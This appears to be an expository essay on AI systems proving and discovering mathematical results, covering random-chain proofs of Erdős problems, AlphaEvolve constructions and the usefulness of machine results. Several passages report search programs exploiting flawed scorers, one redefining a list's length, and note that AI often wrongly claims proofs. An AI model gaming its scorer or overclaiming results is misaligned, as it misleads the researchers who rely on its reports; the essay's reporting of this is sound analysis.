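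This works if the weight 1/(n log n) is sub-invariant. Suppose every number m carries a weight ν(m) and sends it down the chain in the proportions above. The weight is sub-invariant if no number n receives more than ν(n). In symbols, the sum of ν(nq)·Λ(q)/log(nq) over all q > 1 must be at most ν(n). With ν(n) = 1/(n log n), the amount that n receives from nq is

Λ(q) / (nq · log²(nq)).

Mertens proved that the sum of Λ(q)/q for q up to t is about log t, so we can estimate the total by an integral over v = log q, which is (1/n)·∫₀^∞ dv/(log n + v)² = 1/(n log n). Each number therefore receives almost exactly its own weight, and Alexeev and colleagues prove that for n ≥ 2 it never receives more than that weight.

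We can give each n between x and some very large cutoff just enough starting mass to bring its total up to 1/(n log n). Sub-invariance guarantees that this amount is never negative. All of this mass eventually falls below x, so we can find the total starting mass by adding up what arrives there from numbers at or above x. Each n below x receives at most about 1/(n log x) directly from those numbers. The sum of 1/n over all n below x is about log x, so the total is about log x/log x = 1. With the errors included, f(A) ≤ 1 + C/log x for some constant C, which proves the conjecture and shows how fast the extra term shrinks.

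### Why people had missed it

Erdős's 1935 proof and most later work implicitly used a different random chain, which Tao calls the Mertens chain in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (What's new, 2026). This chain always divides by the largest prime factor, so from 12 it can only go to 4, then 2, then 1. The weight it preserves depends on both the size of n and its largest prime factor, and the resulting bound for Problem 1196 is e^γ ≈ 1.781.

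An argument that uses only this chain cannot improve that bound. The same proof covers a larger class of sets, in which one member may divide another as long as repeatedly dividing out the largest prime never leads from one to the other. For that class, e^γ is the true limit. Lichtman reached 1.399 by also looking at the second-largest prime. A comment on Bloom's page, evidently by Lichtman, describes a plan to extend this to the k largest primes, which led to a complicated optimisation problem involving k-dimensional integrals.

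The von Mangoldt chain can remove any prime factor, but the probability of dividing by q depends on n only through log n. Another commenter points out that a weight that depends only on the size of n can therefore reproduce itself. If the chain instead divides by one prime at a time, with probabilities based on how often each prime occurs in n, the calculation introduces factors that depend on how n factorises.

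Random chains were also familiar in combinatorics. Lubell used one in 1966 to study families of sets in which no set contains another. By a general theorem based on linear programming duality, any valid upper bound of this type has a proof by some random chain. So if the conjecture was true, there had to be a chain that proves it, at least up to an arbitrarily small loss. The difficulty was finding one simple enough to calculate with. Tao told Scientific American that people who looked at the problem had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one".

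People mostly report successful runs, so the model's success could have been luck. To check, Arb Research ran GPT-5.4 Pro ten more times on the problem and asked it not to search the internet. Eight runs claimed a proof. Almost all of these built a random chain that hits each number often enough, though none featured the von Mangoldt chain prominently. This suggests that random chains were a natural approach for the model and that the chain in Price's proof was one of several that would have worked. This makes the idea less mysterious, but it is still just as useful to people who had spent years on another approach.

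### Turning one proof into a method

Most of the other proofs run the chain upwards. If a weight ν is sub-invariant, we can reverse the chain by moving from n to nq with probability ν(nq)/ν(n) times the probability of the downward step from nq to n. These probabilities add up to at most 1, and the chain stops with the remaining probability.

Alexeev and colleagues use the downward chain to give a short proof of the primitive set conjecture. They first change the chain so that it stops at primes. Only the steps from prime powers need to change, since a number such as 8 could otherwise jump straight to 1. They redirect that jump to 2. Then they reverse the chain and place a starting mass of 1/(p log p) on each prime p. The reversed chain carries a mass of exactly 1/(n log n) through every n, so no primitive set can have a larger sum than the primes.

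The method also settled a question about even numbers. Lichtman and Pomerance (2019), in *The Erdős conjecture for primitive sets*, call a prime p Erdős-strong if {p} has the largest sum among all primitive sets whose members have p as their least prime factor. They conjectured that every prime is Erdős-strong. Lichtman later proved this for the odd primes, but the case p = 2 remained open. In that case, the claim is that a primitive set of even numbers has a sum of at most 1/(2 log 2) ≈ 0.721. The new proof halves every member of the set, uses the weight 1/(n log 2n), which is sub-invariant for the original von Mangoldt chain, and then starts the reversed chain at 1. Splitting any primitive set by least prime factor gives another proof of the primitive set conjecture.

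The odd Banks–Martin conjecture needed a larger change. Let Q be any set of odd primes. The conjecture is that, among primitive sets whose members have at least k prime factors, all from Q, the set of numbers with exactly k such factors has the largest sum. The von Mangoldt chain is unsuitable because it can skip the numbers with exactly k prime factors. For example, it can go from 12, which has three prime factors, to 3, which has one. Alexeev and colleagues therefore divide by one prime at a time, choosing p with probability proportional to log p · p/(p − 2) times the number of times p divides n. The factor p/(p − 2) is infinite at p = 2, and the conjecture is false if Q is allowed to contain 2.

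Problem 1217 concerns long chains of divisors in a set A that need not be primitive. Suppose each whole number n has weight 1/(n log n) and, for arbitrarily large x, the members of A up to x have about a fraction Δ of the total weight, or about Δ log log x. The claim is that A then contains an infinite sequence in which each term divides the next, with at least about Δ log log x terms up to x for arbitrarily large x.

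For this it helps to have a weight that the von Mangoldt chain preserves exactly, so that the reversed chain never stops. Tao conjectured that one exists, George Lowther proved it, and Will Sawin and Barreto independently found the formula

ν(n) = ∫₁^∞ log n / (ζ(s)·nˢ) ds for n > 1,

where ζ is the Riemann zeta function. For large n this is very close to 1/(n log n). Starting from 1, the upward chain passes through each n with probability ν(n), so at suitable values of x it meets about Δ log log x members of A on average. Some path must do at least as well as the average. A bound on how much the number of meetings varies then shows that a single infinite path can do so for arbitrarily large x.

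The method also has limits. Behrend proved in 1935 that the sum of 1/n over the members of a primitive set up to x is at most a constant times log x/√(log log x). The best possible constant is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. A random chain recovers Behrend's bound and a more general inequality of Ahlswede, Khachatrian and Sárközy, but Alexeev and colleagues could not recover the sharp constant because their proof estimates several quantities only up to a constant factor. They also made no progress on Problem 143, which replaces whole numbers with real numbers that are only approximately primitive. Those numbers seem to have no ordering like divisibility for a chain to follow.

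### What people and AI each did

Alexeev and colleagues describe the use of AI theorem by theorem, and link to the conversation that produced the first proof.

| Result | AI contribution to the initial proof | Human contribution named in the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1196 | GPT-5.4 Pro produced it in an autonomous run | None to the initial proof |
| Problem 1217 | GPT-5.4 Pro produced it in a similar run | None to the initial proof |
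| Short proof of the primitive set conjecture | GPT-5.4 Pro assisted | The downward chain, and two inequalities that make the weight sub-invariant |
| Odd Banks–Martin conjecture | An early version of GPT-5.5 Pro assisted | Not itemised |
| 2 is Erdős-strong | GPT-5.4 Pro helped | Not itemised |

The human authors wrote and reviewed the final proofs, using the AI proofs as starting points where appropriate. ChatGPT also searched the literature, ran numerical checks and suggested extra remarks. The authors kept five of these remarks and discarded several.

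The entry on the primitive set conjecture is the most informative about how the method spread. After the model had proved Problem 1196, people chose the chain for the next problem and suggested the inequalities it needed. The model also proved Problem 1217 on its own, so the work did not divide neatly into AI finding the first proof and people generalising it. For the last two results, the disclosure is too brief to show who had which idea.

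Software also did much of the checking. Math Inc.'s system Gauss formalised a version of the proof of Problem 1196 in Lean. Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, used the company's Codex to formalise the proofs about even numbers and the primitive set conjecture. In What's new, Tao says that finding and verifying the proofs was extremely fast, but working out how they fit with past and future research was still slow and needed experts.

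### Early opinions and later use

Lichtman was the most enthusiastic of the experts. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, Castelvecchi (2026) reports that Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". Lichtman also told Scientific American that he had felt since graduate school that these problems belonged together, and that the new method confirmed it. Tao saw a link between random processes and the study of how integers break into primes. The Decoder quotes him as calling this link a "meaningful contribution" well beyond this one problem, but he also told Scientific American that "the jury is still out on the long-term significance". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who had been unimpressed by earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems, called this one "reasonably interesting" in Castelvecchi's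 article.

By 24 April, eleven days after Price's prompt, Przemek Chojecki had used the method with GPT-5.4 Pro to solve another problem, Problem 858. The problem is to find how large the sum of 1/n can be over a set of numbers up to N. No member of the set may equal another member a times a number whose prime factors all exceed a. The answer is about 0.619 log N.

A summary in the comments on Bloom's *Erdős Problem #858* explains the solution as a flow in which each number n > 1 sends a weight of 1/n to one smaller number. Numbers above roughly N^0.28 send more weight than they receive, and those below it send less than they receive. The best set consists essentially of the numbers above this threshold that send their weight to a number below it. Chojecki could not get the proof from one prompt and described his first write-up as the messy result of exchanges with several instances of the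 model. He worked on Problem 856 at the same time, using much the same method.

Sawin found analogues of the method for polynomials over a finite field, and Ofir Gorodetsky found one for permutations, ordered by deleting cycles. Some of the proofs from Arb Research's runs also contained the beginnings of a continuous version, which people developed into what Alexeev and colleagues call the zeta process. For each s > 1, it produces a random whole number that equals n with probability 1/(ζ(s)·nˢ), and as s decreases towards 1, each new number is a multiple of the one before. A commenter on Bloom's page sketched how this process gives new proofs of weak forms of several classical theorems about prime factors. Tao had hoped for this kind of broader use, but so far it has mainly recovered known results.

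All of this happened within a few weeks, mostly among people who were already discussing the problem on Bloom's site. No later paper by an outside group seems to use the chain to prove something new, although one could easily have gone unnoticed. A November paper on closely related sums, Padhi's *Monotonicity of Erdős sums* (2026), uses a different method. It studies the sums for numbers with exactly k prime factors. The odd Banks–Martin theorem already implies that these sums never increase with k when only odd numbers are included. Padhi proves that these odd-only sums strictly decrease, and that they exceed their limit of 1/2 by about 0.156/2^k. With even numbers included, the sums strictly increase from k = 6 onwards.

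Padhi thanks Lichtman for guidance and used Claude Opus 5 to develop and check the proofs. However, the proofs rely on generating functions and certified computation, and Padhi does not cite the chain paper. This choice of methods makes sense because Padhi needed very precise estimates for one particular family, while the random chain gives a bound that holds for every primitive set.

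## What can people learn from constructions found by search programs?

The proofs about unit distances and primitive sets contained arguments that experts could rework. A search program returns only an object, the code that built it and a score. The score shows how good the object is but not why, so anyone who wants a general theorem has to work out the reason from the object or the code.

### How the search works

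FunSearch (2023) and its successor AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, run the same basic loop. The user supplies a simple starting program and a scorer that the system cannot edit. A language model writes variants of the program. The system runs each variant, scores the object it builds, and shows some of the best programs to the model as examples for the next round. The model stays fixed during the search, although some other systems also train theirs on the problem as they search.

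Searching through short programs, rather than through objects directly, tends to favour structure, because many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions and most mediocre ones don't. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in two ways. In "generalizer mode", the program has to build an object for any size n, and the scorer averages its results over many sizes. In "search mode", the program is itself a search method that gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object so far. Search mode is better at breaking records, but its programs are hard to read, so people can study only the object it finds.

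AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems and beat it on several.

### Two early cases

FunSearch found a cap set in dimension eight with 512 elements, while the previous record was 496. Its more instructive result concerns the constant C for which the largest cap set in dimension n has about Cⁿ elements when n is large. Mathematicians bound C from below with admissible sets, which are collections of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s that describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch raised the best lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184 with an admissible set of strings of length 12.

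When the researchers read the code, they saw that it treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. Rotating the three digits within any group left the set unchanged. They then restricted FunSearch to sets with this symmetry. A group of three digits can take 27 values, but only 11 if rotations count as the same, so for strings of length 24 the number of candidates falls from about 280 billion to at most 214 million. The restricted search raised the bound to 2.2194 and then 2.2202. Reading the code had improved the search, though the researchers still had no theory of why such sets should be symmetric.

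People can also use a program's construction as a starting point for a better one. AlphaTensor found a scheme for multiplying 5 × 5 matrices with entries modulo 2 that uses 96 multiplications, where the previous record was 98. Within days, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer transformed this scheme until they could remove another multiplication, reducing the total to 95.

Later in 2022 they published a general method of this kind, called flip graphs. Each multiplication in a scheme takes a combination a of entries from the first matrix and a combination b from the second, and adds the product to a set c of entries in the answer. We can write this as a⊗b⊗c. If two multiplications share a, the following identity replaces them with two others:

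a⊗b⊗c + a⊗b′⊗c′ = a⊗(b + b′)⊗c + a⊗b′⊗(c′ − c).

Such a flip doesn't reduce the number of multiplications by itself, but after many random flips, two multiplications may share two of their three parts and can then be merged. Researchers can use this method without understanding why AlphaTensor's scheme works, and they can also start from the schoolbook method instead. In 2025 Moosbauer and Michael Poole restricted the flips to symmetric schemes and reached 93 multiplications for 5 × 5 matrices with ordinary numbers, down from 97.

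### From examples to a theorem

AlphaEvolve's work on Nikodym sets led to a proof that covers infinitely many cases. Let p be a prime, and consider the p^d points whose d coordinates are remainders modulo p. A set N of these points is a Nikodym set if every point, whether or not it is in N, lies on a line whose other points all belong to N. The whole space has this property, so the challenge is to remove as many points as possible while keeping it.

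The obvious method is to remove points at random. About p^(d−1) lines pass through each point. If we remove each point with probability δ, a line stays intact with probability about e^(−δp). Every point needs at least one intact line through it, so δ can be at most about (d − 1) log p/p. At that limit, this removes about (d − 1)·p^(d−1)·log p points.

AlphaEvolve ran in generalizer mode on many large primes. Its first promising construction in three dimensions used complicated high-degree surfaces, which Deep Think, a Google reasoning model, had trouble analysing. Terence Tao and his three coauthors simplified the construction by hand, using lower-degree surfaces and more probability. Tao gave the proof in *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (2025). In every fixed dimension d ≥ 3, the simplified construction removes about ((d − 2)/log 2 + 1)·p^(d−1)·log p points. In three dimensions,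 the coefficient rises from 2 to about 2.44.

Removing a surface helps because it leaves more lines intact than removing a random set of the same size. For example, a typical line misses a quadratic surface with probability about 1/2, but misses a random set of that size with probability only about 1/e ≈ 0.37. The points on the surface still need separate treatment. AlphaEvolve's construction was not the best possible, but it led people to consider surfaces.

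AI systems did more of the work on the related Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional set for primes p that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Deep Think proved that the set has exactly p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points, and AlphaProof formalized the proof in Lean. The improvement was small, because the earlier bound had the same first two terms and an unspecified error of order p. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so people checked it by hand. They also found that most of the construction matched a published one.

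Sometimes the object is easier to learn from than the program. Suppose that random numbers X, Y and X + Y each have entropy (a measure of unpredictability) at most H. For another fraction s = a/b, X + sY has entropy at most 2H, because X and Y determine it. The problem is to find the best constant, meaning the smallest one that can replace 2. For s = −1, mathematicians knew that this constant lies between 1.77898 and 1.834, and AlphaEvolve improved the lower bound only in the eighth decimal place. But when Georgiev and colleagues ran it on hundreds of similar problems, the distributions it found looked like bell curves on a grid. This led them to a lower bound for every s, and they then guessed and proved a matching upper bound. Together, the bounds show that the best constant falls short of 2 by an amount of order 1/log(2 + |a| + |b|).

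In another problem, the search revealed an oversight by the researchers. They were comparing the roots of a polynomial, which had to add up to zero, with the roots of its derivative. They expected the best constant in one inequality to be (n − 2)/n for a polynomial of degree n, but for odd n AlphaEvolve's examples ruled out constants only up to a lower threshold, about 0.543 instead of 0.6 for n = 5. Their estimate was exact only when all the roots had the same size, and an odd number of nonzero real roots of equal size can't add up to zero. They conjectured the corrected inequality, and Tang later proved it.

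### When there is nothing general to learn

Some record-breaking objects prove a bound but have no visible pattern that suggests a formula. One problem is to find how low the peak of the probability density can be for the sum of two independent random numbers drawn from the same distribution between −1/4 and 1/4. AlphaEvolve lowered the best known value from 1.50992 to 1.5032, but with a highly irregular distribution. Damek Davis then tried several other optimisation methods and could not improve on it. For a related problem, AlphaEvolve's best function has 50,000 steps.

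More searching can produce better numbers without better understanding. AlphaEvolve set records for packing 26 and 32 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Bérczi, Hashemi and Klüver (2026), in *Flow-Based Extremal Mathematical Structure Discovery*, beat both records with a small neural network that they trained on such packings. In other cases, older human ideas could be improved further. AlphaEvolve used a set of 54,265 integers to raise a bound on sums and differences from 1.14465 to 1.1584. Mathematicians then reached 1.173 by returning to methods closer to the original construction.

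A high score may also come from a flaw in the scorer. Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on a solved problem, which asks for the smallest possible proportion of triangles in a graph with a given proportion of edges. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs. The scorer plotted each graph as a point, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and rewarded a small area under the lines. But the true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two valid points can pass below it. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off these bulges, and it scored better than the true optimum. Georgiev and colleagues replaced the straight lines with bounds that hold for every graph, and the search then converged to the right curve. They could spot the error because they knew the answer, but an open problem has no known answer to check against.

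On another problem, AlphaEvolve produced functions so irregular that the scorer's numerical integration gave impossible values. A proof or an exact calculation would expose both tricks, but someone who first looked for a pattern in the output could waste a lot of time.

A third difficulty is that a real pattern may hold only for small cases. In one problem, AlphaEvolve searched for a set of N = √p remainders modulo p with few distinct pairwise sums and products. A known construction keeps both counts at about N^(3/2). For p near a billion, AlphaEvolve did slightly better, with sets built from Gaussian integers whose norms have only small prime factors. The AlphaEvolve paper concluded that this advantage would disappear as p grew. In constructions like this, the gain in the exponent shrinks like 1/log log N. The gain still looks substantial here because N is only about 32,000, which makes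 log log N about 2.3. Testing a few larger primes would hardly have revealed the decline, since log log N grows so slowly.

### How mathematicians used AlphaEvolve

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 11 mathematicians from universities in the US and Europe who used AlphaEvolve for three months. They ranged from people who rarely wrote code to regular programmers. After a 45-minute introduction, the mathematicians chose their own problems, mostly in combinatorics, geometry and probability, and ran more than 2,300 experiments. The researchers interviewed them after three or four weeks and analysed the interviews together with usage records and messages from a shared discussion channel.

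The mathematicians usually started with the score chart, the objects and pictures of the objects rather than the programs, which could be over 1,000 lines long. They used short AI summaries to decide which programs to examine more closely. Some let a search continue after it had found a good answer, hoping for a simpler one. If they suspected a new strategy, they tried to extract the idea and apply it elsewhere. One participant could not tell whether a result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy".

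Participants put much of their effort into the scorer. One wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few hyperplanes as possible, but the search stalled because the score did not reward progress towards a better solution. The participant asked about giving partial scores to programs that cut most of the edges, but added that cutting 99% of them is very different from cutting all of them. A developer then suggested a heavy penalty for missed edges, which would let the search explore while still favouring complete solutions. Programs also often exploited the scorer. One created a new type of list and redefined its length.

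The study is good evidence of how people work with these outputs, but weaker evidence of how often people learn something general from them. It comes from the DeepMind team that built the interface, and the participants had no strict limits on how much computing they could use. Bäuerle and colleagues cite three resulting papers as examples, but don't report how many experiments led to a theorem.

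### A pattern in binary digits

*Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026), one of those three papers, contains the clearest 2026 example of people generalising a construction found by search. It studies permutations of the numbers 0 to n − 1. In the Bruhat order, one permutation lies below another if we can turn the first into the second by swapping two entries at a time, with each swap increasing the number of pairs in the wrong order. An interval contains every permutation between a lowest one, x, and a highest one, y.

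Some intervals are hypercubes. In a hypercube of dimension D, the permutations correspond to the 2^D settings of D on–off switches, and moving up means turning switches on. In his thesis, Reading showed that D can be about 3n/2. Large hypercubes are rare in small examples, so a natural guess was that D grows at most linearly with n.

The team searched for pairs x, y with a large d-invariant, a number that is quick to compute and that they suspected was related to hypercubes. They had reached 2n − 4 for even n and 2n − 5 for odd n by hand. FunSearch reached 2n − 5 with about $10 of model calls and a manual adjustment to its program. The team then gave AlphaEvolve these bounds as a hint and scored its programs on every n from 10 to 50. The values still seemed to be about 2n after several hours, but after a night they were growing faster than any multiple of n. This run would have cost about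 $70 at public prices.

The winning program was long, and most of it did nothing useful. It contained a random search that almost never ran, and it considered many recursive constructions but always chose the same one. The team noticed that doubling n seemed to turn a value α into 2α + n, which gives m·2^(m−1) when n = 2^m. They then found a simple description of the permutations for these n. Each entry of x is its position, written as m binary digits and reversed. For n = 8, position 1 is 001, which becomes 100, or 4. The whole of x is 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7, and y is the same list backwards.

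Within days they could explain why this works for every m. A permutation can be drawn as n dots on an n × n grid, with one dot in each row and column. The permutations between x and y are exactly those with one dot in every block that has n cells, sides that are powers of 2, and a position that comes from repeatedly halving the grid. Any block of twice that size, cut in the same way, then contains two dots, and the second is either higher or lower than the first, which gives one binary choice per block. These larger blocks come in m shapes, with 2^(m−1) of each, so the hypercube has dimension m·2^(m−1).

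For n = 1,024, this gives dimension 5,120, compared with 1,534 from Reading's bound. Counting permutations shows that no hypercube can have more than twice the new dimension.

The team had already found the pair for n = 8 by hand, but they recognised its binary pattern only once they had a program that produced such pairs for every length. They nearly missed it again because of how they scored programs. Some earlier programs had also reversed binary digits, but they did badly when n was not a power of 2, so the search discarded them. Ellenberg and colleagues point out that the best possible value never falls as n grows, so they could have credited each program at size n with its best result for any size up to n. Those early programs would then have scored well.

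The theorem also has consequences in geometry. Each pair x, y defines a geometric space, and its d-invariant equals the number of independent scaling symmetries in a natural family. Mathematicians once thought that this number was at most n − 1, but in the new examples it grows like n log n. The usual scalings of the coordinates account for at most n − 1 of these symmetries. No one has yet found an explicit description of the others that explains where they come from.

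## How often does a machine result lead to further human work?

The unit distance and primitive set proofs led to new theorems within weeks, but people chose to study them because they were striking. To estimate how often a machine-generated solution leads to further human work, we need to know how many problems AI systems tried, how many they solved, and how many of those solutions other people later used.

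OpenAI's October 2026 release is a good place to start, because the company disclosed roughly how many problems its model attempted. Leech and colleagues compiled these figures four days after the release:

| Outcome | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | about 4,000 | |
| Problems with a claimed result | 372 | about 9% of attempts |
| Full solutions | about 234 | 63% of results |
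| Special cases solved | about 100 | 27% of results |
| Counterexamples | 78 | 21% of results |
| Results with a complete Lean certificate | about 156 | 42% of results |

The rows overlap because a counterexample can also be a full solution. OpenAI claims to have fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. The company planned to add more Lean proofs, which may be why Buzzard's count of 290 results with Lean code is so much higher.

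Within days, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 papers because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) still gives these numbers in November, and no later tally seems to exist. The true number of flawed papers is probably higher, since a few days of reading can't uncover every error. Liu also reports that OSVerify, an AI system for checking proofs, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Mistakes can range from slips to fatal gaps, so the theorems may still be true.

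### Successes and failures

In January 2026 Tao said that, among the Erdős problems people had solved with AI, the more difficult or original solutions needed more human work. The solutions AI produced entirely alone were short and mostly followed a standard technique, and people often found a very similar result in the literature. In some of the more difficult or original solutions, people and AI worked out the proof together over a long exchange. In the most difficult ones, people did most of the mathematics and used AI for code, numerical work or references.

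In figures from July, *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists about 120 cases of AI activity on Erdős problems with little human involvement. Comparable work already existed in about half of these cases, and in nearly 40 of them people knew about it beforehand. People played a significant part in at least 116 other cases.

By then the best autonomous solutions were both difficult and original, though Tao's tradeoff may still hold for a typical result. Models had found the main ideas for Problem 1196 and the unit distance counterexample on their own, and W. T. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the counterexample for publication in the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. In October, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a human author of one OpenAI proof would receive "an instant Fields Medal", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026).

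Tao has also warned about survivor bias. In a discussion of Problem 1196 quoted in heise online's *Creative solution*, he pointed out that people run thousands of instances of these models on Erdős problems but report only the runs that succeed at least partly. In Alon and colleagues' paper, Melanie Matchett Wood makes the same point about the unit distance proof, noting that readers don't see all the times AI wrongly claimed a proof. She expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

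Even when the number of attempts is public, the resulting rate can be misleading. Google DeepMind's run on 700 Erdős problems gave 13 answers, but *From Solvers to Research* warns that this figure mixes new solutions with ones already in the literature. Liu counts four problems, or 0.6%, that the system solved on its own. The 700 were simply the problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The site also gives a rough rate for people before the recent wave of AI solutions. It changed 111 problems from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025 (Quanta Magazine, 2026), or between five and six a month, although some of those solutions were also old.

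Researchers can avoid some of this bias by fixing the problems in advance. In February, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research in a project called First Proof. According to Liu, experts judged about five of the solutions from OpenAI's model correct, and most assessors accepted six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) goes further by testing models on randomly sampled conjectures. It also separates proofs that appear original from those that follow easily from known results. This distinction matters for follow-up work because a routine consequence of a known theorem is unlikely to give anyone a new idea.

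### What a count of follow-up papers would measure

No one seems to have counted the papers in which people use the October results. In *Cited by AGI*, DePue counts citations in the opposite direction. OpenAI's 722 papers contain 16,576 references, to work by 9,399 human authors. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) measures how often mathematicians disclose using AI in their papers, whether or not they built on an AI result.

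A useful count would have to distinguish between kinds of use. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examines the ten results that OpenAI released in August. Wolfram MathWorld, an online encyclopedia, had already added them to eleven of its entries. These additions make the results easier to find, but they are weaker evidence of the results' value than a paper that uses an argument from one of the proofs. Some follow-up papers develop related material, such as the cases in which an inequality becomes an equality, without necessarily relying on the original proof. Authors outside OpenAI may also have used AI, so their papers are not necessarily the work of people alone.

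Other papers explain a machine-generated solution without extending it. In August three people working with Claude found Hadamard matrices of all twelve sizes below 2,000 for which none was known. (A Hadamard matrix is a square array of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions.) Four mathematicians then analysed the structure of these matrices. Such analysis may be necessary to find a general construction, but it should not count as a new theorem.

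The number of follow-up papers can also be misleading. The Jacobian conjecture was that a polynomial map with a constant, nonzero Jacobian determinant, which makes it invertible near every point, is invertible everywhere. In July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove it in three or more dimensions. *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026) reports that tens of sequel papers appeared within a week, many written with a lot of help from AI. By that measure the counterexample would be one of the most fruitful results of the year, but Liu notes that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which it leaves open.

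We would also need to compare machine-generated solutions with human results of similar age in the same fields. Weinreich points out that many good human papers have never been cited, so a low rate of follow-up would not by itself show that machine proofs are less useful. By early December the October papers were only two months old, and it can take longer than that to absorb a single 200-page proof.

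### Answers, tools and methods

A machine-generated solution can help people just by showing them which answer is right. Wood claims that the same experts would have found the unit distance counterexample themselves, but this assumes they would have spent as much time searching for it as they later spent on the machine's proof. Without that proof, nobody had any particular reason to bring them together. We can't test what would have happened without it, but the sum-product disproof is some evidence that knowing the answer helps. The mathematicians who found it returned to the search for a counterexample after seeing OpenAI's, though by then they also knew what kind of number field to try.

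Daniel Litt, another of Alon's coauthors, thinks such problems may stay open because people settle on a wrong belief or don't know the relevant field. Mathematicians choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results have come from working through whole lists of problems.

People gain more from knowing an answer when it is surprising. Most mathematicians already believe the Riemann hypothesis, so a proof would give them little reason to change direction. But it would confirm the many theorems that people have proved only by assuming the hypothesis.

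A solution can also show that a tool from one field works in another. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, searched 38 of the 372 October results for reusable ideas, with an AI model doing the first reading of each. Many of the 38 applied an established theorem in a new setting.

One example is the proof that Thompson's group F, a much-studied infinite group, is not amenable. Roughly, a group is amenable if it has finite subsets that hardly change when we multiply every element by one of the group's generators. The proof uses a map f from a 1983 theorem by Benyamini and Sternfeld. This map sends an infinite-dimensional ball into itself and moves every point by at least some fixed distance, but never stretches distances by more than a fixed factor. The proof assigns a point of the ball to each element of such a subset by applying f to the average of the points assigned to related elements.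 If F were amenable, these averages would nearly agree, and f would hardly move one of them, which is impossible. Group theorists can now look for other problems where the same map would help.

The most useful solutions contain a new method. The random chain from Problem 1196 is still the best-developed example, but Xie gives another from the October release. It concerns circuits that compute a yes-or-no function of n bits using layers of AND and OR gates. OpenAI's model described a function for which every three-layer circuit needs more than 2^(c√n) gates, whatever the constant c, once n is large enough.

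The key lemma is about a logical formula in which some of the inputs have been fixed at random. It rewrites what remains as a combination of simpler formulas, added and subtracted with various coefficients. The expected total size of these coefficients stays bounded no matter how many clauses the original formula had. Xie combined the lemma with older techniques and announced that, for every fixed number of layers D ≥ 3, the same function needs at least

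2^(c·(n log n / log log n)^(1/(D−1)))

gates, where c > 0 depends only on D. The proof is due to appear in a separate paper.

So far, the 38 results have led to one new theorem. Xie chose these results because the problems were famous. Xie found no new theory on the scale of perfectoid spaces, a framework now used throughout arithmetic geometry. But the lemma shows that a person can extract part of a machine's proof and use it to go beyond the original theorem.

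### Gowers's hints

Gowers has suggested a way to measure how difficult a proof is to find, based on discussions with his research group in Cambridge. He takes a proof's complexity to be roughly k, the length in bits of the shortest list of hints an expert would need to complete it. An expert without hints could in principle try all 2^k possible strings, so Gowers proposes a measure something like 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to reconstruct the proof from the hints. Each extra bit doubles the number of strings to try, so there are about a thousand strings of 10 bits and about a billion of 30 bits.

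Common advice would have a short code. "Look for a counterexample" might take only one bit, since the main alternative is to look for a proof. But Gowers thinks surprising hints should count for more. If experts thought there was only a 1 in 16 chance that a conjecture was false, for example, the hint to look for a counterexample could count as four bits. For the unit distance problem, other hints would be to generalise Erdős's grid and, as Will Sawin suggested, to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers's impression is that the full list would be fairly short.

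When Gowers first heard about the result, he thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering whether machines would soon replace mathematicians. He was relieved to learn the next morning that it had found a counterexample. He could imagine a machine finding one by trying many things and eventually getting lucky, but a proof seemed to require a major new idea. Guth and Katz's proof on distinct distances, for example, introduced tools that solved many further problems. Gowers guesses that an expert would have needed much longer hints to find that proof.

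The October release shows that AI systems can do much more than find counterexamples, since 79% of its results are of other kinds. This would not have surprised Gowers, who bet in May that AI would soon solve many problems that people could not dismiss as easier than expected.

But a general proof can also have a short list of hints. "Use the Benyamini–Sternfeld map" is a brief hint, though few people would have thought of it. The proof of Problem 1196 applies to every primitive set, yet GPT-5.4 Pro found some kind of random chain in most of Arb Research's reruns. The proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 is 199 pages long, but the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Nobody seems to have estimated how long the hints for the October proofs would be, so we can't yet tell how difficult those proofs are in Gowers's sense.

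A proof with short hints may also be easier to build on, because other mathematicians can pick up its idea quickly. Both the unit distance counterexample and the random chain seem to have short hints, and both led to several new theorems within weeks. Gowers's measure is based on how hard an idea is to discover, which is a poor predictor of how useful it will be.

### Proofs without understanding

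Some mathematicians object that a proof doesn't advance mathematics unless people understand it. William Thurston made the classic case for this in his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*. After he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, people left the subject. He partly blamed his own papers, which did little to help others learn his way of thinking.

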